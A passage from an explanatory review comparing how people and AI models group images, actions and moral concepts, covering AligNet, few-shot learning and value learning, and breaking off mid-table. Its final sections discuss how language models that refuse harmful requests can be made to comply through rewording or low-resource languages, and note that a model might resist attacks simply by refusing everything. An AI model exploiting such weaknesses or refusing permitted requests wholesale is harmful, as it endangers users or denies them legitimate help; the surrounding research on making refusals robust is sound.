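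Which group to use as the standard depends on what the model is for, and no statistical method can settle it. For a tool that sorts X-rays, radiologists' judgments are more relevant than the public's, while a shopping site's model needs to match the judgments of its customers. Researchers can at least score the model against each group separately, to show whether it disagrees with all of them or only one.

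### Similarity depends on context

Even one person's judgments change with the situation. The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought this made similarity nearly useless as a basis for theory. *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (Goodman, 1972) starts from the idea that two things are alike if they share many properties. If any group of things counts as a property, every pair shares the same number. In a world of three things, for example, any two belong together in exactly two groups: the pair itself and all three. With n things, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² groups. Counting shared properties therefore can't show that a fox is more like a cat than like a starfish. Some properties have to matter more than others, and Goodman argued that their importance shifts with context and interest.

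Nelson Goodman's "Seven Strictures on Similarity" uses the example of luggage at an airport. A bystander may compare bags by shape or color, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by owner and destination. None of them is wrong about which bags are alike. A model that groups bags by weight would disagree with the bystander and agree with the pilot.

Goodman accepted that if many laboratory methods give closely matching maps, they can provide a standard measure of similarity under laboratory conditions. People's maps of tools and reptiles in the study by Suresh and colleagues met this test fairly well. But Goodman denied that such a measure shows how alike things are in ordinary life, where conditions vary. By this reasoning, a disagreement map shows how a model differs from people clicking through pictures online, and the difference could shrink or grow if those people were doing a different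 task.

In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) argued against treating similarity as distance. The distance between two points is the same in both directions, but people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. Distances also obey the triangle inequality, which means that the direct route between two points is never longer than a route through a third. Tversky's counterexample is that Jamaica is like Cuba because they are geographically close, and Cuba is like Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica is not like Russia at all.

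Cosine similarity is the same in either direction, and it limits how dissimilar two items can be when both are similar to a third. If the cosine is 0.9 for Jamaica and Cuba and 0.9 for Cuba and Russia, it must be at least 0.62 for Jamaica and Russia. So even a model with complete information about the three countries could be unable to match people's judgments on all three pairs.

Tversky proposed comparing lists of features instead:

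S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

A and B are the features of a and b, and f measures how prominent a set of features is. The first term adds the prominence of the shared features, and the other two subtract the prominence of the features that only one of the items has. The constants θ, α and β weight the three terms. Suppose the prominence is 5 for the features China and North Korea share, 4 for those only China has, and 1 for those only North Korea has. If θ is 1, α is 0.8 and β is 0.2, the similarity of North Korea to China is 5 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 3.4. The similarity of China to North Korea is 5 − 3.2 − 0.2 = 1.6.

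Asymmetry is less of a problem for odd-one-out triplets, because no item is the standard for the others. It matters more in the anchored task, where a model scored by cosine may disagree with people only because cosine gives two items the same score whichever one is the anchor.

Context effects can also be smaller than they first appear. Tversky reported that changing the set of items changes which features people use to group them, and so how similar the items seem. Evers and Lakens repeated these experiments in 2014. According to FORRT's replication record *Features of similarity*, they found an average effect of 4.75 percent, but no clear effect (0.41 percent) in an analysis designed to exclude a competing explanation. Researchers should therefore test whether context explains a disagreement before assuming it does.

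### Letting the weights change

The distance model can survive much of this criticism if its weights vary with the context, as in the 1986 work of the psychologist Robert Nosofsky. A simple version of such a distance is

d(i, j) = w₁|xᵢ₁ − xⱼ₁| + w₂|xᵢ₂ − xⱼ₂| + …

where the x's are the items' positions on each dimension and the w's are weights that change with the context.

In another of Goodman's examples, three glasses contain water, hydrochloric acid, and water with red dye. Suppose the first dimension is redness and the second is whether the liquid is safe to drink. Someone looking at the glasses might give redness a weight of 0.8 and safety 0.2. The water is then 0.2 from the acid and 0.8 from the dyed water, so the dyed water is the odd one out. A thirsty person who knows what is in the glasses might use weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The water is then 0.9 from the acid and 0.1 from the dyed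 water, so the acid is the odd one out, even though the glasses have kept the same positions on both dimensions. Within any one context, however, these distances are still the same in both directions, so the weights would also have to depend on direction to reproduce the case of China and North Korea.

In April 2026, *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* applied this idea to modern image models. It used judgments from people who saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. The researchers turned each answer into triplets, each containing the two chosen pictures and one that the person had not chosen. The central picture served as the context, and the unchosen picture counted as the odd one out.

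They then compared two ways of adjusting a model's similarities. One applied the same linear transformation to every picture, much like a linear probe. The other also used the central picture c to set the weights:

s(i, j | c) = xᵢ · (A_c xⱼ)

A_c is a table of weights that a small added network computes from the central picture. In one triplet, the pictures showed a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, and the central picture was a deer. People rejected the canoe. The fixed version rejected the dog, because the canoe and the cart are both vehicles. The context-sensitive version rejected the canoe, as people had, because it gave more weight to the animals in the pictures.

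The table shows odd-one-out accuracy in percent for the original models and for versions retrained with AligNet.

| Model | No adjustment | Fixed adjustment | Adjusted for context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6 | 59.0 | 65.7 |
| DINOv2, retrained | 57.7 | 59.8 | 68.7 |
| SigLIP | 47.1 | 58.2 | 68.2 |
| SigLIP, retrained | 57.1 | 59.5 | 68.5 |
| ViT | 38.6 | 46.0 | 53.9 |
| ViT, retrained | 57.9 | 58.5 | 67.2 |

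The reported gain from context, up to 15 percent, is relative. In accuracy, the gain over the fixed adjustment is about seven to ten percentage points. A bootstrap on held-out data showed that chance could not plausibly explain the gain for any of the six models. The same representations can match people better when the weights vary, so part of the gap measured with a fixed formula is due to the formula.

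The share is probably smaller for THINGS, whose triplets have no central picture. In this experiment, by contrast, people were asked only to compare pictures with the central one, so a model that ignores it lacks information that people had. The conversion also assumed that the two pictures a person chose were more like each other than like the one passed over, although people were never asked about that.

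Context doesn't fully explain every model's disagreement with people either. Adjusting for it raised the original ViT's score by eight points, but the model still scored lower than every AligNet-trained model did without the adjustment, so its main problem was how it arranged pictures.

### Naming the context

Researchers can also reduce the effect of context by stating it in the question. Wang and colleagues asked people which of three pictures was the odd one out in a particular respect, such as lighting, pose or background. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best unmodified model they tested, gave the same answer as a randomly chosen person 58.4 percent of the time. The team compares this with a human consensus of 67.5 percent.

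That comparison overstates the gap. The consensus figure is the chance that two votes drawn from the same small set agree, but the same person's vote can be drawn twice. With about 4.7 votes per question, correcting for this brings agreement between two different people down to roughly 59 percent, about the same as Gemini's. A model can still score higher than that. One that the team trained on its own data reached about 64.7 percent, so Gemini was missing something that a model could learn. The answer format may explain some of the shortfall, because Gemini rated each pair from 0 to 10, and rating scales had also caused trouble for GPT-3.

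Naming the aspect limits what a question can test. As Goodman pointed out, to say that two things are alike in being red is only to say that both are red. A question about color therefore tests whether a model can recognize color, but doesn't show how much weight the model gives color by default. Asking only about color would have missed GPT-3.5's neglect of redness, for example.

### When people's grouping is worse

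The three glasses also show that the majority can be wrong for a given purpose. People who see only photographs of the glasses will probably pick the red liquid as the odd one out. A model with access to the labels on the bottles might pick the acid. An odd-one-out score would count the model's choice as an error, but anyone choosing a drink would be better off with the model's grouping.

Experts often judge similarity differently from other people. Asked to pick the odd one out from a shark, a dolphin and a bat, most people would probably choose the bat because the other two swim. A zoologist might choose the shark because the other two are mammals. Neither answer is wrong in general, but the zoologist's is more useful for predicting which animals feed their young on milk. Muttenthaler and colleagues accept that human judgment is full of flaws and contradictions, and that a technical system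 perhaps shouldn't match it perfectly.

A capable model could have such an advantage in any field it knows better than the people who supplied the judgments. But high scores on other tasks don't show that it has one. ViT-L, for example, is very good at telling categories apart but not at grouping them. If developers could dismiss a disagreement because the model is capable, the map would never lead to a correction. They need evidence about the particular grouping, and the best evidence is an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's sense of similarity. In the glasses example, that outcome is which liquids burn, and for the animals it could be biological facts that the researchers didn't use to form the groups.

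### A short test

When a map flags a concept, researchers can make these checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. Test the concept again with new triplets and new people, and correct for the number of concepts tested. If the gap disappears, it was probably sampling error.
2. Collect about 20 answers per triplet and score the model only where at least 16 people agree. If the gap disappears, the model was failing on questions without a clear answer.
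3. Score the model against several groups, including the people who will use it. If it matches one group and not another, the result depends on whose judgments count.
4. Name the relevant aspect in the question, for people and model alike. If the gap disappears, the model can use the concept but gives it a different default weight, which is a problem only where something relies on the default.
5. Compare both groupings with expert judgments or a measurable outcome. If the model's grouping predicts the outcome better, the human answers are the wrong standard for this concept.

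If the disagreement remains after all five checks, the model probably groups these things badly, and researchers can start looking for inputs where this makes it act wrongly.

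## Whether closing the gap makes models behave better

If bad groupings cause bad behavior, a model retrained to group things as people do should make fewer mistakes. Researchers have tested this by changing the groupings of particular models. They have also compared many existing models to see whether those that agree more with people perform better. These comparisons can show that agreement predicts performance, but agreement may not be the cause.

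### How AligNet retrains a model

The simplest way to change a model's groupings is to train it on people's answers to the THINGS triplets. This works badly because the 4.7 million answers cover only 1,854 pictures. Lampinen and Greff explain that powerful models immediately overfit to so few images and forget many of their earlier skills. When Muttenthaler and colleagues tried it on two models, the models nearly always became less accurate at recognizing ImageNet classes from one example.

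AligNet therefore uses the human answers to adjust one model, the teacher, which then labels a much larger set of triplets for other models, the students. The teacher is a large version of SigLIP that represents each picture with 1,152 numbers. The team left the teacher's network unchanged and fitted a linear probe to its output. The probe was trained to match VICE's estimates of how people's answers would split, with a penalty on large distortions that kept each picture's nearest neighbors mostly the same. The teacher's odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS rose from 44.2 to 61.7 percent.

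The team then ran ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures through the teacher and grouped similar ones into clusters. They drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probability for each possible answer.

In the last step, the students learn to reproduce those probabilities. If p is the teacher's probability for a pair and q is the student's, training minimizes

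Σ p log(p / q) + λ‖θ − θ*‖²

The first term sums the mismatch over the three pairs in each triplet and averages the sums over many triplets. The second penalizes changes in the student's weights θ from their original values θ*, to preserve what the student has already learned. For example, if the teacher gives lizard and dog a probability of 0.70, lizard and fern 0.18, and dog and fern 0.12, while the student gives 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, the mismatch is 0.29. If training changes the student's probabilities to 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, the mismatch falls to 0.02. Unlike a linear probe, this training changes the whole network.

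### What improved

The team tested the students on tasks that don't involve similarity judgments. One was one-shot learning, in which a simple classifier sees one labeled picture per class and then labels new pictures. The retrained students did better than the original models in 32 of 40 comparisons across ten collections of pictures. The largest gain the team highlights was for DINOv2, whose accuracy on pictures of cat and dog breeds rose 2.7-fold.

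BREEDS is a set of four tests in which the examples of a category change between training and testing. A classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then be tested on poodles and German shepherds. AligNet raised accuracy for every type of model on all four tests. Before retraining, the smallest of three ImageNet classifiers did best and the largest did worst, but afterwards the order reversed. The largest, ViT-L, gained the most, and it had also been the worst at broad groupings in *Levels*.

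ImageNet-A contains ordinary photographs that people recognize but models tend to get wrong. All the models in the main comparison improved on it, by up to 9.5 percentage points, but the medium-sized classifier, ViT-B, still named only 15 percent of the pictures correctly after retraining.

The benefits were smaller for blurred or noisy pictures, where accuracy rose by 1.8 points on average, and for drawings and sculptures, where it rose by 1.4. The SigLIP models got slightly worse. SigLIP2, a newer and stronger model, gained almost nothing on the robustness tests and lost accuracy on some. According to the team, clearer concepts don't help when blur or an unusual artistic style causes the error. If so, correcting a model's groupings will prevent only some of its mistakes.

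### The same training without human judgments

Besides bringing the students closer to people's judgments, AligNet trained them with a larger and stronger teacher model and on triplets chosen to contain a related pair. Either change could improve a model without any human judgments. As a control, described in the supplement to their paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the training with a teacher that had not been fitted to people's answers. The table shows the percentage of THINGS triplets on which the students then agreed with people.

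| Student | Original | Unaligned teacher | Aligned teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 34.9 | 47.5 | 60.5 |
| CapPa | 40.6 | 47.0 | 62.1 |
| SigLIP | 43.2 | 46.4 | 62.5 |
| DINOv2 | 51.2 | 49.5 | 62.1 |

The human judgments account for most of the gain in agreement in most of these models, but for much less of the gain in one-shot learning. The aligned teacher gave better one-shot accuracy than the unaligned one in 80 of 110 combinations of model and picture collection. This advantage was statistically significant but small compared with the improvement over the original models. The team concludes that the few-shot gains come largely from the teacher and the training method. DINOv2's success with cat and dog breeds fits this conclusion, since THINGS triplets rarely test such fine differences.

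The choice of triplets also affected one-shot accuracy, which was consistently lower for students trained on randomly drawn triplets. Triplets built from ordinary ImageNet labels, with two pictures from one class and one from another, worked as well as triplets built from the teacher's clusters. Some of the apparent benefit of human-like concepts may therefore come from practice at matching related pictures.

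Human judgments may matter more for BREEDS. The SigLIP teacher improved on all four tests when the team retrained it on its own labels, with no stronger model to learn from. The team credits the human part of the data, but practice on well-chosen triplets could also explain the improvement. Results from a network with no earlier training are more informative. After learning only from AligNet's triplets, it agreed with people on THINGS almost as often as the other students did, matched them on two of the BREEDS tests, and came close on the other two. Yet its one-shot accuracy on ImageNet was about 27 percent, compared with 56 percent for a SigLIP model of the same size. Good broad groupings seem to be nearly enough to recognize an unfamiliar breed as a dog, but not to tell a thousand classes apart from one example each.

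The comparison of teachers that would settle the matter covers one-shot learning, not BREEDS or ImageNet-A. AligNet also changed all of a model's groupings at once, so it can't show that moving lizards closer to other animals, for instance, reduced errors on lizards. To test that, researchers could train one student on all the labels and another on labels without the lizard correction, then compare their errors on lizards and on everything else.

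The human judgments did at least change which pictures the models represent as similar. The team compared two versions of ViT-B, one trained by the aligned teacher and one by the unaligned teacher. They picked the 200 pairs of pictures for which the two versions' similarities differed most, with both pictures in a pair coming from the same ImageNet class, and asked 49 people how similar the content of each pair was. People's ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with the aligned version's similarities and −0.12 with the unaligned version's. The unaligned version may have been separating pictures by color or style. However, the team told people to ignore superficial visual features, which may have favored the aligned version.

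### The U-shaped relation

Well before AligNet, Sucholutsky and Griffiths argued in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (January 2023) that increasing a model's agreement with people can help or hurt, depending on how much it already agrees with them. They predicted a U-shaped relation, in which models with very high or very low agreement learn better from few examples than models in between.

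Their argument treats learning as communication. A teacher sees a new object and describes it to a student by answering questions such as "Is it more like the cat or the starfish?" The student interprets each answer using its own similarities. If the two disagree about a fraction ε of such comparisons, that fraction of the answers will mislead the student. Information theory gives the useful information in each answer as

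C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

When teacher and student always agree, C is 1 and every answer is fully informative. When they disagree on 10 percent of comparisons, C is 0.53, so the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers. At 40 percent, C is 0.03 and the student needs about 34 times as many. At 50 percent, the answers are useless. At 90 percent, C is 0.53 again, because a student who knows that most answers are wrong can reverse them.

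To test the prediction, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image models with more than 425,000 human similarity judgments. They measured few-shot learning on CIFAR-100 and found the predicted U shape. They also compared the five models that agreed most with people, the five closest to the average, and the five that agreed least. The table shows the percentage of pictures each group named correctly, with agreement measured using triplets.

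| Test | Most agreement | Average agreement | Least agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | 44.6 | 18.4 | 30.0 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys, statues) | 54.3 | 41.8 | 50.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches) | 40.3 | 29.9 | 37.0 |

With only five models per group, differences in general ability could produce these gaps. Sucholutsky and Griffiths therefore also analyzed all 491 models, controlling for each model's ordinary ImageNet accuracy. They squared each model's distance from the average level of agreement, so that very high and very low agreement both gave large values, and correlated the result with performance. For triplet agreement, the correlations on the three tests were between 0.16 and 0.18, so agreement explained about 3 percent of the variation. The relation was stronger for one-shot learning on CIFAR-100, where agreement explained about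 20 percent. It was weaker for pictures less like those in the human judgments, such as handwritten digits.

The theory may not explain why the least human-like models did well. It predicts that models learn well when they give the opposite of people's answer more often than not. But on THINGS triplets, even the worst classifiers scored close to chance, and the theory puts models that guess at the bottom of the U. The survey also placed the bottom at the average model, which may not disagree with people half the time.

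Differences between model families are another possible explanation. All the BEiT models agreed very little with people but learned well from few examples. Almost all the MobileNets, which are small networks, had low to medium agreement and learned poorly. A few families like these could produce a U even if agreement had no effect on learning.

AligNet's control experiment also gives a reason not to treat the U as a rule for changing a model. Training with the unaligned teacher moved ViT-B from near-chance to middling agreement with people, where the U would predict worse few-shot learning. But across the students in general, that training kept most of the one-shot gain. The network trained only on AligNet's triplets agreed well with people but learned poorly from one example, so high agreement isn't always enough for good few-shot learning, though Sucholutsky and Griffiths suggest it often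 is.

Even so, the survey is evidence against treating every disagreement as a fault. Some models that group pictures very differently from the way people do still learn quickly and handle unusual images well, so a low overall score doesn't show that a model's concepts are useless. Sucholutsky and Griffiths add that for problems such as protein folding, a model should match the physical laws rather than human intuition. But a BEiT model that learns well on average could still confuse lizards with plants.

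### Agreement and robustness in later studies

Since 2025, several studies have looked for a simple link between human-likeness and good performance in image models, with mixed results. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) tested 118 models against adversarial attacks, which change a picture too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a model misclassify it. The study compared each model's accuracy under attack with its scores on 106 benchmarks, many of which measure how closely a model resembles human or animal vision.

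Average similarity to human behavior explained 7 percent of the variation in accuracy under the weakest attacks and had no clear relation to accuracy under stronger ones. Many individual behavioral benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness to the stronger attacks. The best predictors were much narrower benchmarks, which measured how a model responds to texture or whether it recognizes objects by shape instead of texture. The benchmarks in this analysis test object recognition and brain responses, so the result may not carry over to similarity judgments. But it suggests that scoring each property separately could predict failures that an overall score does not.

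Robustness doesn't guarantee agreement with people either. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared people's judgments of 1,008 images with those of 17 of the most robust classifiers available. All 17 agreed with people more than chance but less than people agree with one another, and the more robust ones didn't agree with people any more than the others did. Since all of them were highly robust, the comparison had limited ability to show whether agreement rises with robustness.

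*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports that image models whose representations more closely resemble human brain activity also tend to generalize better. The benefit may depend on the task. According to earlier research summarized in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), matching human similarity judgments helps models retrieve pictures but may hurt their ability to classify them. Anyone who corrects a model's groupings should therefore test the model on the task it will be used for.

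### Learning human values from feedback

For safety, it matters more whether human-like similarities help a system learn what people consider wrong. For example, a household robot might take some candy without paying and get a low rating from its owner. If the robot represents stealing candy and stealing money as similar, it can learn from this small offense to avoid the larger one. Otherwise, it may have to steal money too before it learns that this is also wrong.

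Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this idea in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023, presented at NeurIPS 2024). They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a storekeeper or refusing to pay a taxi driver after a ride. Two hundred people rated how similar the actions were. Another 200 rated each action from 0 to 100 on ten values: morality, compassion, fairness, honesty, integrity, loyalty, enjoyability, difficulty, and effects on social status and popularity.

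The agents in the experiment faced a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs it doesn't know. On each of 1,000 turns, an agent saw ten actions drawn from a set of 25, chose one, and received a reward close to people's average rating of it. An action rated below 50 counted as a bad choice. In a second phase, the agent chose among the other 25 actions using only what it had already learned.

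Each agent used a fixed table of similarities between actions, taken from one of about 20 language models. To predict the rating of an untried action, it combined the ratings of actions it had tried, giving more weight to similar ones. In a simple case with two tried actions, the prediction is

ŷ = c(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + s)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the two ratings, measured from the midpoint of 50, s is the similarity between the two tried actions, and c is the new action's similarity to each of them. Suppose stealing the quarter scored −40, refusing to pay the driver scored −30, and s is 0.5. If c is 0.6 for some other form of cheating, the agent predicts −28, or a rating of 22, and will probably avoid it. If c is only 0.1 in the agent's table, the agent predicts about −5, or a rating of 45, and may well try it.

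Wynn and colleagues measured how closely each model's similarity values matched people's ratings, then correlated the closeness of the match with the agent's results. The table shows the correlations with the number of bad choices, so a negative number means that agents with more human-like similarities made fewer bad choices.

| Value | While learning | With new actions |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.14 | −0.69 |
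| Compassion | 0.13 | −0.56 |
| Fairness | −0.18 | −0.34 |
| Honesty | −0.12 | −0.29 |
| Integrity | 0.22 | −0.51 |
| Loyalty | 0.10 | −0.56 |
| Social status | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| Popularity | −0.20 | −0.58 |
| Enjoyability | −0.15 | −0.22 |
| Difficulty | −0.17 | 0.22 |

On new actions, more human-like similarity judgments were associated with fewer bad choices for every value except difficulty. Wynn and colleagues suspect that people have no common standard for difficulty, because it depends on a person's abilities.

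The results during learning are less encouraging. The correlations were weak, and for morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, the more human-like agents made slightly more bad choices. Wynn and colleagues found that the extra choices were rated just below 50, and that these agents made far fewer very bad choices. Their average reward was also higher for all four values. So for these values, human-like similarities make learning safer only if the severity of bad choices matters more than their number.

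A control experiment compared people's similarity ratings with similarities based only on the length of each description. When the task was to learn morality, agents using human similarities made about 38 bad choices in 1,000 turns, and those using length made 594. When the reward was the length of the description, agents using human similarities made 72 bad choices and those using length made 31. Human-like similarities therefore help agents learn things that depend on human judgment, but can make them worse at learning other things.

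This design gives better evidence of causation than comparing image models does, because the agents differed only in their similarity tables. Performance also improved as Wynn and colleagues gradually moved each language model's table toward the human one. One reason may be that people judge two actions to be similar partly because both are wrong. In that case, the human table already contains some of the moral judgments the agent is supposed to learn. This would still help a real system, but the benefit might come from information about values rather than from a generally human-like way of grouping things.

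The simulations in the same paper didn't show a U shape. Performance fell steadily as agreement fell, and below a certain level the agents did worse than a learner that ignored similarity. The two papers make different assumptions. Sucholutsky and Griffiths assume that a student can discover that its similarities are reversed and correct for it, whereas the agents in the bandit experiment had fixed similarities and relied on them.

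That is also the main reason to be cautious about applying the result to current AI systems, which can reason about an action without relying on its similarity to earlier ones. Wynn and colleagues gave a text version of the task to nine chat models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. Most made fewer than one bad choice per run on average. Agreement with people's similarity ratings still predicted fewer bad choices, but only weakly (a correlation of −0.16). Because the task was so easy for these models, it can't show whether human-like similarity judgments would prevent bad choices in harder situations.

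In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested how training a model on one value affects others. They trained four open language models to follow single values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, then used scenarios in which two values conflict to measure how each model's behavior changed on other values. The more similar a model's internal representations of two values were, the more training on one tended to strengthen the other (correlation 0.45). The similarity of the values' written descriptions was almost uncorrelated with this effect (0.05).

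Liu and colleagues' results show that how a language model groups values is related to how it behaves after training. They don't show that human-like groupings are safer, because the study compared values within models and didn't ask people which ones seem alike. Liu and colleagues also cite research in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. A similarity test might reveal such a link before training if it used the model's activations on examples of each behavior. A test that used descriptions of the values would probably miss it.

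## Moral and harm-related concepts in language models

A language model that refuses a harmful request may comply when someone puts it in an unfamiliar form, even though a human reader would still recognize its purpose. People may recognize harm by comparing new cases with familiar ones, much as the simulated agents of Wynn and colleagues could learn about stealing money from examples of stealing candy. A model may instead have learned which kinds of wording to refuse. If so, comparing how people and models group harmful acts could show where refusals are likely to fail.

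### Prototypes and typicality

Prototype theory, which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch developed in the 1970s, describes how people might make such comparisons. The more something resembles a category's central cases, or prototypes, the more strongly it belongs to the category. This degree of resemblance is called typicality. For example, a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

Moral categories may work the same way. Beating a stranger is a central case of harm, mocking a classmate is a less central one, and forgetting a friend's birthday barely counts. If a list of numbers x represents each act, a simple way to define the prototype is as the average of the category's n members:

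p = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

The typicality of an act x is then its cosine similarity to the prototype p, cos(x, p). The table gives invented typicalities for the category of harmful acts.

| Act | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Beating a stranger | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Mocking a classmate | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Forgetting a friend's birthday | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Comforting a lost child | −0.60 | 0.79 |

This model misses differences in degree within the category, since it places the forgotten birthday about as close to the prototype as the beating. It also fails to separate harm from its opposite, since it places comforting a child nearly as close.

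### Moral categories in 23 models

In *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*, Li, Teng and Wang (2026) looked for both faults in 23 language models. They took their human standard from Social-Chemistry-101, a large collection of short statements about everyday behavior with people's judgments of them. They turned these judgments into about 251,000 lists of numbers, which they call moral vectors, and compared the relations among the vectors with those among the models' internal representations.

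The models failed to represent either the difference between opposed moral categories or the finer differences in how typical examples are of each category. The team calls this "moral indifference" and also found it in larger models, models with different designs, and models that had gone through alignment training, which teaches a model to give helpful and harmless answers.

Li, Teng and colleagues reported the same pattern, again in 23 models, in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (September 2026). The two papers share three authors and apparently use the same set of judgments, so the second is not an independent replication.

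The human data also differ from the triplets in the THINGS studies because people judged each act separately instead of comparing acts. Two acts count as similar if people judged them similarly. By this standard, stealing a bicycle should be close to lying to a friend and far from buying a bicycle. A language model has to represent what a sentence is about as well as whether the act is wrong, so it would reasonably place the two bicycle sentences close together. People might do the same if asked only which sentences were most alike. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from comparing a general-purpose representation with a purely moral one.

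Under that explanation, the mismatch would be harmless only if it did not affect how the models behave. Both papers tested whether it does by changing the representations.

### Training the structure instead of the answers

The March paper used a sparse autoencoder to find features in the open model Qwen3-8B that each responded to a single moral concept. The team then rearranged the relations among these features to match those among the human moral vectors. The changed model won 75 percent of pairwise comparisons on Flames, a separate set of adversarial prompts. This win rate doesn't measure how often either model's answers were harmful.

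In the September paper, Li and colleagues introduced a more direct method, representational similarity optimization. Ordinary training on moral judgments shows the model an act and rewards it for producing the right verdict, by minimizing

−log p(correct verdict | act)

Representational similarity optimization doesn't grade the model's answers at all. It adjusts the internal representations until the relations among them resemble the relations among people's judgments. A simple objective of this general kind is

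Σ (Mᵢⱼ − Hᵢⱼ)²

where Mᵢⱼ is the similarity of acts i and j inside the model, Hᵢⱼ is their similarity according to people's judgments, and the sum runs over pairs of acts. Suppose the model gives a similarity of 0.98 both to beating and mocking and to beating and comforting, while people's judgments imply 0.70 and −0.60. The first pair adds 0.08 to the sum and the second adds 2.50, so training mainly pushes beating and comforting apart. AligNet works in a similar way for image models, although it matches the probabilities of triplet answers instead of the similarities themselves.

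The September paper compared the two kinds of training on the same 251,334 human annotations. Training on responses taught the models the intended verdicts but left their arrangement of moral categories largely unchanged. It also made the models more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Training on structure improved the verdicts less but made models of several sizes more robust on a range of benchmarks and against several kinds of attack.

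The annotations were the same, so the difference can't come from better data. This is the most direct evidence so far that correcting how a language model groups moral concepts makes it safer, and that a test of its verdicts could miss the problem, since a developer who looked only at verdicts would have preferred the training that made the models easier to attack.

A model can give the right verdicts without a human-like structure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it represents returning a lost wallet as (10, 0.2) and keeping it as (10, −0.2). The cosine is 0.999, so the two acts are represented as almost identical. An output layer that uses only the sign of the second number can still classify returning the wallet as right and keeping it as wrong. But if rewording the request adds 0.3 to the second number, the value for keeping the wallet rises to 0.1 and the verdict flips. Had the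 second numbers been 5 and −5, the same rewording would not have changed either verdict. Training on verdicts can leave the two acts this close together, because it requires only a difference that the output layer can detect, whereas training on structure has to move them well apart.

This explanation is plausible, but there are others. Training a chat model on a large set of short verdicts might weaken its existing safety training, which would explain the greater vulnerability without involving moral categories. The gain from training on structure might also come partly from the general effect of spreading representations out. This possibility deserves serious attention because in AligNet's control experiment, a teacher without human judgments produced much of the benefit. An equivalent control here would be to train one model on people's judgments and another on the same judgments shuffled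 among the acts. Researchers would also need to check that the models still answer harmless requests, since a model could resist attacks simply by refusing everything.

Two other studies make the link between structure and safety more credible. Models that reliably refuse harmful requests in English often comply in languages with little training data. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* traces this to the models' representations, where harmful and harmless prompts are closer together in those languages than in English. However, a model that understands a language poorly would probably be worse both at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones and at refusing the harmful ones, so the poor separation may not cause the failure to refuse.

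*BIRD* describes a method that trains a student model to copy the structure of a teacher model's representations. Combining it with training on preferred and rejected answers improved the safety of language models. The method also worked in image classification with teachers 25 times smaller than their students. Because the structure comes from a teacher model, these results support training on structure in general more than they support using human judgments.

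### Moral foundations in 14 models

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) reached a much more favorable conclusion about what models represent. They studied 14 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They began with about 200 short scenarios for each foundation and a further set about breaches of social convention, such as bad manners.

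For each foundation, the team averaged the model's activations over the matching scenarios and subtracted the average over a contrasting set:

v = mean(activations for care) − mean(activations for the contrast)

They scaled v to a length of 1 and took its dot product with the activations for any new text, which measures how far the text lies in the "care" direction. They tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled by moral foundation. This is a demanding test because the posts come from ordinary conversation and were not used to set the directions.

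The team measured the gap, in standard deviations, between the scores of labeled posts and those of a social-convention baseline. In the seven models without instruction tuning, the gap was significant for all 35 combinations of model and foundation, ranging from 0.16 to 0.71. It was largest for sanctity in Qwen2.5-7B. Overall, authority was the most clearly represented foundation and loyalty the least. Since these models had learned only to predict text, the team concludes that moral structure emerges without alignment training.

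The results are good evidence that the information is present, but the scores of labeled and baseline posts overlap heavily, so Yu and colleagues are generous in calling the foundations highly separable. If the two groups of scores formed bell curves of equal width, a separation of 0.71 would mean that a labeled post scored higher than a baseline one 69 percent of the time. A separation of 0.16 would mean about 55 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance. The team also reported each foundation at the layer where it separated best.

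Alignment training affected the directions differently across model families. It increased the separation for care by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B but reduced it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. In the untuned Llama-3.1-8B, the direction pointed the wrong way in a third of the layers, so posts about a foundation scored below the baseline. Instruction tuning reduced this to 4 percent of layers.

The team then added each direction to a model's activations while it answered a questionnaire about moral foundations. Adding more of the "care" direction raised the model's scores on the care questions, and subtracting it lowered them. Scores changed almost linearly with steering strength in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. Steering also shifted answers about political ideology and personal values as moral psychology would predict.

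The directions therefore affect what models write, which a correlation with human labels can't show. But the main outcome was a questionnaire, and a model that agrees more strongly that people should be kind might still comply with a disguised harmful request. Steering can also push a model into a state that no ordinary text would produce, so it doesn't show how much the model relies on the direction when it isn't steered.

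### Whether both results can hold

The findings of Li and colleagues and of Yu and colleagues look contradictory, but the two groups measured different things.

| | Li and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
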